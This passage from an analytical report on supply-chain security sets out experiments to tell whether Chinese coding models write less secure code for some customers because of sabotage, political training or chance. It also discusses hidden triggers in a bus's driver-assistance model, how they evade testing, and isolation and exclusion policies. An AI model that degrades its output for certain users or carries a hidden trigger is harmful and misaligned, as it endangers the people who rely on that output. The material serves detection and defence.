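The disappearance is weaker evidence than it sounds. Hirundo has to compare the gaps before and after the alteration, and each has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the difference between them has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 6.9 points. Even a fall from 11 points to zero is only 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Hirundo would also need to use the same method to remove something unrelated from another copy, because any large change to the weights might affect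 the code.

Sabotage is the least likely explanation, mainly because the effects are so weak. A planted trigger normally works almost every time. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found accidental triggers in many normally trained coding models and confirmed that they are less effective than planted ones, so a gap of 8 or 11 points looks more like an accident. A saboteur would also gain little from a slightly higher rate of random flaws, which any hacker can find and use, and "a United States federal agency" would be a very poor secret trigger. The results can't rule sabotage out, however, because a supplier that wanted to be able to deny it would prefer a modest effect that looks like poor workmanship, as Crypto AG's owners did.

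### An experiment to separate the explanations

Outsiders could learn a lot by giving political training to a model that has had none:

1. Take an open-weight model from a Western developer and make two copies.
2. Fine-tune one copy on several thousand censored answers about Tibet, Taiwan and similar subjects, with no code among them. Fine-tune the other on the same number of answers about neutral subjects.
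3. Have the original, both copies and several Chinese models write code for 50 tasks and 20 customers, describing each customer in ten different ways.
4. Run every program, attack the ones that work, and report refusals and failures separately.

If wording is the cause, the gaps will change direction from one description of a customer to the next and appear in all the models. If political training is the cause, the copy with the censored answers should write weaker code for the sensitive customers, however the testers describe them, and the other copy should not. That result would show that political training can produce the effect without sabotage.

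If the Chinese models show a consistent gap and neither copy does, sabotage becomes more plausible. But the developers' political training may have been more extensive than the copies' imitation of it. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need the training data, where they could look for insecure programs paired with particular customers.

The testers also need enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. At rates like Hirundo's, with 600 programs per customer, an 11-point gap would equal four standard errors and would remain statistically significant after correction for hundreds of comparisons.

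Researchers with a Chinese model's weights have two further options. They can compare versions from before and after the later stages of training, when developers shape a model's answers. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias to those stages in this way. Researchers can also weaken political patterns in the model's internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes one such pattern in DeepSeek and Qwen models, which corresponds to agreement with the Chinese government and can be strengthened or weakened while the model is running. If weakening it made the code the model writes for an American contractor more secure, and weakening unrelated patterns didn't, that would be good evidence for the political explanation.

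If a model writes insecure code, the company using it doesn't have to wait to find out why. Insecure code is equally dangerous whatever caused it, and the company should review the model's code as carefully as code from any other source.

### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose the bus unit passes every test. The auditors can calculate how high its failure rate might still be. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

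(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is approximately −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So p is approximately 3/n, and the auditors can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that.

After 10,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.03%. If each of the operator's 400 buses passes 200 pedestrians a day, the fleet has 80,000 encounters a day, and a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 24 missed pedestrians a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the auditors would need three million clean trials. The trials must also be independent, so 10,000 consecutive images of the same street don't count as 10,000 trials.

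The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. Trials run only in summer give little evidence of how a model will behave in snow. An auditor who saw 100 harmless answers to Dubiński and colleagues' road-trip question could put the rate of harmful answers to that question below 3%, but the rate for the fishing-trip version was 8.7%.

A secret trigger is an extreme case of the same problem, because the supplier can choose one that will almost never occur by accident. If a backdoor activates only near a particular poster, the unit could pass three million trials without it and still fail every time a bus drives past the poster.

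Auditors can test some kinds of trigger exhaustively. A bus's 15-year life covers about 5,500 dates, and a test bench can go through them all in a few days. But a trigger that combines a date with one of 500 bus stops has 2.75 million possibilities, and adding the hour of the day makes 66 million. At ten seconds per trial, one bench would need about 21 years to try them all.

The auditors therefore have to get some of their test conditions from other checks. Decompiled code may contain a date or a position to try, and trigger inversion may produce a suspicious image. They can also guess what a saboteur would want, such as stopping the buses during a national emergency, and test the unit under those conditions. This improves their chances of finding a trigger if they guess correctly, but it doesn't give them a number like 3/n for the triggers they haven't thought of.

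## Isolating or excluding what cannot be verified

An operator that can't rule out a hidden trigger in the driver-assistance unit can still limit the damage by controlling what reaches the unit, what the unit can make the bus do, and how the bus runs without it. Several governments have also started to ban such products by supplier, country or place of manufacture.

### Ruter's test inside a mountain

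Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, wanted to know how much remote access its electric buses allowed. In August 2025 it took a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL into a mine at Sandvika, near Oslo, for what Bus-News calls the "Lion Cage" test. ScandAsia reports that the rock blocked all radio signals, so engineers could examine the buses without outside interference.

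The engineers checked whether the cameras could send pictures out and whether anyone could reach the controls from outside. The cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive software over the air, so changing its software required plugging in a cable. The Yutong bus had a mobile link with a Romanian SIM card. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, this link gave the manufacturer access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Experts also found security flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. The platform's provider has since fixed them, but an outsider might have used such flaws to get into the update channel without Yutong's help.

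Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus or make it unusable. Fortune (2025) quoted those words but also wrote, more strongly, that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off. Ruter described a route to the power controls but didn't report that anyone had stopped a bus that way. It also gave no evidence that Yutong had misused its access or planned to.

The test also can't show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, because the Dutch bus was three years older. A commenter quoted in Sustainable Bus's *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* attributes the risk to remote updates rather than the bus's origin, and notes that the new Mercedes eIntouro also has remote updates.

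Yutong called remote control of its buses technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the vehicle's controls. This contradicts Ruter, and the two could settle the dispute by having Yutong try to change a harmless setting in a test bus's battery controller without the operator's approval. If the change took effect, Yutong's denial would be wrong. Yutong also said that it keeps its European data encrypted in Frankfurt, but this addresses who can read the data rather than who can control the bus.

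Denmark and Britain opened similar inquiries in November 2025, and *Sicherheitsbedenken bei den China-Bussen?* (Kotas, 2026) reports that Zurich's operator has had to respond to concerns about its new Yutong buses. According to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026), the Danish review found no documented security gap specific to Chinese buses. That is compatible with Ruter's findings, since any bus with remote updates has the same weakness.

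An Australian television programme commissioned a demonstration on a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese pickup truck. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) explains that the task was to simulate the manufacturer's remote access and show how someone could abuse it, so the researchers assumed they had that access. BYD objected that the "hacker" had tapped into the truck's wiring, according to the headline of Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). This objection would matter if the researchers had claimed to break in remotely, but they were showing what someone could do after getting in.

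### Cutting or filtering the connection

Ruter found that the Yutong bus was easy to isolate because its systems were only loosely connected and a single route linked its critical functions to the outside world. An operator can close such a route by removing the SIM card. Norwegian investigators concluded that this would prevent remote shutdown but also disable other essential services, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*.

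Removing the card from the driver-assistance unit would stop remote commands, malicious updates and data leaks over the mobile link. It would not stop a backdoor triggered by a date or a poster, or communication over a second, undocumented radio. Mechanics would also have to install each update by hand, which would take 200 hours for a fleet of 400 buses at half an hour per bus.

A filter keeps some of the useful functions. The operator puts its own small computer between the unit and the modem, and this computer allows only the connections on a list. For example, the unit may send fault logs to one named server, but nobody can open a connection to the unit. If the unit encrypts its messages, the operator can see their destination and size but not their content. The contract should therefore let the operator decrypt the traffic, because otherwise the supplier could hide a command in an ordinary-looking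 reply.

Since May 2025, Lithuania has barred companies from countries it regards as hostile, including China, from remotely accessing the control systems of new solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. Owners can still use Chinese inverters, but someone other than the Chinese supplier has to manage them.

Isolation will probably get harder. Ruter's experts compared today's buses to a car from 2016 and expect later generations to depend much more on connected systems. Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*, reports that China will also require connectivity in its home market, where new vehicles with driver assistance will have to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. Exporters may need a separate design for buyers who want to switch these functions off.

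### Limiting what the unit can do

The operator can also put a second device, such as a radar from another supplier, between the unit and the brakes. Suppose the camera unit misses 2% of pedestrians, the radar misses 5%, and their mistakes are independent. The operator then has to decide which of them can apply the brakes. The table also includes a third sensor that misses 5%.

| Who can brake | Pedestrians missed, no backdoor | Pedestrians missed if a backdoor blinds the camera unit | Can the camera unit brake alone? |
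|---|---|---|---|
| Either the camera unit or the radar | 0.1% | 5% | Yes |
| Only both together | 6.9% | 100% | No |
| Any two of the three sensors | 0.4% | 9.8% | No |

Letting either device brake on its own protects pedestrians, but a malicious camera unit could then throw passengers to the floor by braking for no reason. Requiring both to agree prevents this but lets the camera unit block all automatic braking. With three sensors, no single supplier can force or block braking, though the operator has to buy and maintain more equipment. The percentages are too optimistic if the sensors fail together, for instance in heavy snow or because they contain the same supplier's chip.

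A simple controller can reduce the harm from false braking by limiting the force and duration of each automatic stop, and its program can be short enough to verify formally. However, the limits will sometimes make a genuine emergency stop too weak.

### Fallbacks and traffic logs

A fallback has to work without the suspect component. On the bus, the driver's pedal should reach the brakes by a path that the unit can't block, and drivers should practise with the unit switched off so that they don't come to rely on it. This protects against a unit that fails obviously, but less well against one that fails to react to a pedestrian and gives no warning, because the driver may notice too late.

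The best fallback against a command that would stop the whole fleet is equipment from another supplier. If half the buses come from a second supplier, the first can stop only the other 200. The operator then has to stock two sets of spare parts and provide two kinds of training. Grid operators have a similar problem with inverters. The continental European grid keeps fast reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, so a supplier who could switch off 10,000 megawatts of inverters at once could overwhelm them.

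Logs can reveal tampering and help investigators afterwards, though they cannot prevent it. The operator should record traffic on its own filter, since a malicious unit could falsify its own log. The operator can then compare each connection with the supplier's declared list of destinations. A hospital that did this would have noticed the Contec monitor trying to reach a university's address. But logs will not reveal a backdoor that works without sending or receiving messages, and the operator has to pay somebody to read the alerts. The records may also contain personal data, such as drivers' movements.

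### Why every update reopens the audit

Auditors approve a particular version of the software, and an update replaces it. Ruter is introducing a mechanism that delays signals to the bus so that it can examine updates before they reach the vehicle. An operator can also compare the new binary with the old one, check that it matches the source code, run it on a test bench, and, in a fleet of 400, install it on four buses for a month before the rest. An update that disables buses immediately would then stop only four. The trial would miss an update that disables buses after six months, and it might delay an urgent repair to most of the fleet by a month.

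How long it takes to audit an update depends on what has changed. If the update alters 500 lines of braking code, an auditor can read them in two or three hours and then trace the paths they affect. Retraining a model usually changes nearly all its weights, so comparing it with the old version doesn't narrow down what to check, and auditors have to repeat the search for backdoors and the behaviour tests. At ten seconds each, the three million trials needed to show a failure rate below one in a million would take one test bench 347 days. Even ten benches would need 35 days, which is too slow if the supplier releases a new model every month. The operator should ask for security repairs separately from new models, so that it can accept the repairs without accepting a new model.

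### Freezing a version or accepting the supplier's access

An operator can avoid auditing each update by freezing the version it has already audited. But known flaws then remain unfixed, and attackers can find them by comparing the old software with the repaired version other customers received. In late 2023, American authorities disrupted a network of hijacked routers that Chinese state hackers were using to hide their attacks. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer got security updates. Freezing is reasonable for a bus unit with no outside connection, but dangerous for a router, which connects directly to the internet.

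The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran into this dilemma when it barred new foreign-made drones and routers. Its rules also prohibited changes to barred equipment, which would have cut off security updates for devices that people already owned. It therefore suspended that part of the rules, and the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended the suspension until at least January 2029. Suppliers of equipment the government calls an unacceptable risk may therefore keep changing its software, and they generally don't have to tell the FCC about smaller changes. The FCC probably made the right choice, since flaws in unpatched routers are a proven danger, but a malicious supplier could still use updates to tamper with devices.

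A third option is to have another company maintain the software. That company needs the source code, the build tools and a way to sign its builds, so an operator has to negotiate for these before buying.

### Rules that exclude suppliers

If none of these measures is good enough, the remaining choice is to leave the component out. A government can make that choice for everyone, as Britain did with Huawei's 5G equipment. The main American and European measures differ in what sets them off:

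| Measure | Trigger | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US connected-vehicle rule | A Chinese or Russian company designed, made or supplied the part, or controls the carmaker | Communication systems and software for fully automated driving, in vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) | Software ban in force since March, starting with 2027 models; hardware ban starts with 2030 models |
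| Executive Order 14420 | The energy secretary finds a link to a listed foreign entity and an undue risk | Foreign-made equipment for power stations and high-voltage networks | Signed 26 August; detailed rules due around 24 December |
| FCC Covered List | Production abroad, or a named company | New models of drones, home routers, power inverters and advanced robots; named companies' products | In force; inverters and robots added 28 July |
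| US order on DeepSeek | Use of a named company's models | Federal civilian agencies, including products that others built with DeepSeek | Published in October |
| Proposed EU Cybersecurity Act | A supplier from a country that the EU considers a cybersecurity concern | Eighteen critical sectors, with compulsory removal from mobile networks | Proposed in January; needs approval from the European Parliament and member governments |

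None of them requires proof that anyone has tampered with a product. They are based mainly on origin and control, so the evidence they require is similar to what a buyer collects when investigating a supplier.

### The connected-vehicle rule

The American rule on vehicles does not cover city buses because they are too heavy. In January 2025 the Commerce Department promised a separate rule for trucks and buses "in the near future", Trucking Dive reported. As of August 2026, however, the responsible office had imposed no new restrictions, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

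Even in a car, the hypothetical driver-assistance unit would be mostly exempt. The rule in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) covers automated driving only if the system can do all the driving. It would therefore allow a Chinese pedestrian detector that only warns and brakes, but prohibit a Chinese modem and its software. This makes some sense if the main fear is remote control, but it does not cover triggers that need no connection.

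Before selling a new model, a manufacturer has to certify that no Chinese or Russian company supplied the restricted parts, and keep supporting documents such as a parts list. A false statement can lead to penalties. The manufacturer does not have to show that the software is free of backdoors, and an update alone doesn't require a new certificate. The rule also exempts software components finished before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control alters them afterwards. The rule therefore ends the supplier's access but leaves any existing backdoor in place.

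Manufacturers can apply for an exception, and here the government does look at security. Applicants have to explain how they would limit the Chinese or Russian government's influence and what technical controls they would use, such as checking the software. The Commerce Department approved Volvo Cars in May 2026 and refused Polestar a month later, although China's Geely is the majority owner of both (Euronext describes them as sister brands). Polestar even builds one of its models in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US* (2026). There may be a good reason for the difference, but the department doesn't publish its decisions, so other manufacturers can't learn from it.

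Congress may replace this system with a broader ban. In early December 2026, members of both parties and both chambers agreed on a bill that would exclude Chinese vehicles for at least 15 years. Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* reports that a House vote was due the following week and required a two-thirds majority. The latest text also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026).

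### Grid equipment, routers and DeepSeek

Executive Order 14420 covers transformers, large batteries, grid-connected inverters and control systems, along with their software and remote access, but not local distribution networks. The listed entities include countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and companies they control. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) also lets the energy secretary order owners to isolate, monitor, disconnect or replace equipment they already have. The secretary must first consider whether the grid would stay reliable and whether replacements are available. Suppliers may qualify for advance approval or agree to protective measures in return for permission.

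Buyers don't yet know which purchases the order will block. Mayer Brown (2026) says the order needs further rules before it can work, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that companies are still at risk in the meantime. Because the order applies to deals begun after 26 August, a utility that orders Chinese inverters in November could learn in January that it is not allowed to install them.

The FCC's list used to name companies such as Huawei, but recent additions cover whole categories of foreign-produced equipment "regardless of the nationality of the producer" (FCC, 2026). For example, an inverter made in Germany by a German company is now on the list. "Foreign-produced" means anything that fails the Buy American test, which includes a minimum share of domestic parts (Thompson Hine, 2026). Older models that are already approved can stay on sale (Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced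 Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026).

The exemptions have little to do with tampering. They favor domestic production, which may make supplies more secure, but an American factory can install a backdoored program as easily as a foreign one. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a router supplier can get approval for up to 18 months by disclosing its ownership and supply chain and presenting a timetable for manufacturing in the United States. In August the government also exempted inverters that qualify for a tax credit for domestic production.

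The FCC also voted in July to bar devices containing key hardware from listed Chinese companies, and in October to stop Chinese laboratories from testing equipment for the American market, according to *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026).

The DeepSeek order seems to make no exception for isolated systems. Its wording would apparently ban a product based on DeepSeek's weights even on a computer with no outside connection.

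The EU has so far relied on advice. Its 2020 guidelines encouraged member states to keep high-risk suppliers out of 5G networks, and many did little. Under the January 2026 proposal, mobile operators would have three years to remove key components once the Commission had listed the suppliers. Major EU laws usually take more than a year to negotiate, so the proposal was probably not yet in force in late 2026.

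### The case for exclusion

Exclusion can be much cheaper than verification. Suppose the bus operator needs two auditors at €100,000 a year each to check updates for 15 years. That costs €3 million, or €7,500 for each of its 400 buses, so buying from a trusted supplier would be cheaper even if each unit cost €2,000 more. Verification could become the cheaper option if many operators shared the work, because the same two auditors would cost €75 per bus in a national fleet of 40,000 with identical software.

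The stronger argument for exclusion is that no audit, not even a decade of work like that in Banbury, can rule out a later government order to the supplier. Such an order cannot affect the network through the supplier's equipment if none is installed there.

Partial bans may also leave much of the risk in place. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tougher rules, told the FCC that thousands of approved devices still contain components from listed companies. Manufacturers do not have to disclose where all their non-radio parts come from, so neither buyers nor regulators can easily find these components. This is a good reason to require parts lists whether or not a government bans anything.

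### The case against

Bans raise prices, though perhaps less than their opponents suggest. The technology industry association CCIA estimates that the FCC's restrictions based on place of manufacture could cost about $4.4 billion over five years, according to its Disruptive Competition Project. That is less than $3 per American per year, and CCIA has an interest in a high estimate. The government didn't offer a better estimate for routers. Wallsten (2026) objects in *The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong. It Knew Better* that the FCC imposed the router ban without public comment or a published comparison of costs and benefits.

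Countries whose suppliers are excluded can retaliate. After Sweden barred Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020, Chinese operators gave the Swedish company Ericsson a much smaller share of their contracts. Ericsson's sales in mainland China in the second quarter of 2021 were 2.5 billion kronor (about $290 million) lower than a year earlier. In 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron, citing security risks. Many observers saw this as a response to American export controls.

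A ban can also leave too few suppliers. According to Hively (2026), *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*, no consumer Wi-Fi router is entirely American-made. The router ban can therefore work only through exemptions. If most buyers then choose the same few approved products, a single flaw will affect more buyers at once, and the remaining suppliers will have less reason to accept demands for source code or control over updates.

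Products from trusted suppliers are not necessarily secure either. SolarWinds was an American company, Newag's customers were railways in its own country, and the hijacked Cisco and Netgear routers carried American brands. The routers were vulnerable because nobody was patching them any more, which a rule about origin would not have changed.

The American rules are partly meant to protect industry, which makes them harder to judge as security measures. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, one of the vehicle bill's sponsors, began his statement with American manufacturing and mentioned data collection only later. A country may reasonably want to keep its car factories, but it can do that with a tariff or subsidy, without making any claim about backdoors.

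The case for exclusion is strongest when a supplier can change many devices at once, a failure could hurt people, and the buyer can't cut off the supplier's access without losing the product's main function. Large inverters that their maker controls nearly meet these conditions, unless someone else can manage them, as Lithuania requires. The Yutong bus does not, because Ruter can isolate it. For products like the bus, a rule against remote access without the owner's consent would address the danger more directly than a ban based on origin, and it would also apply to the Mercedes.
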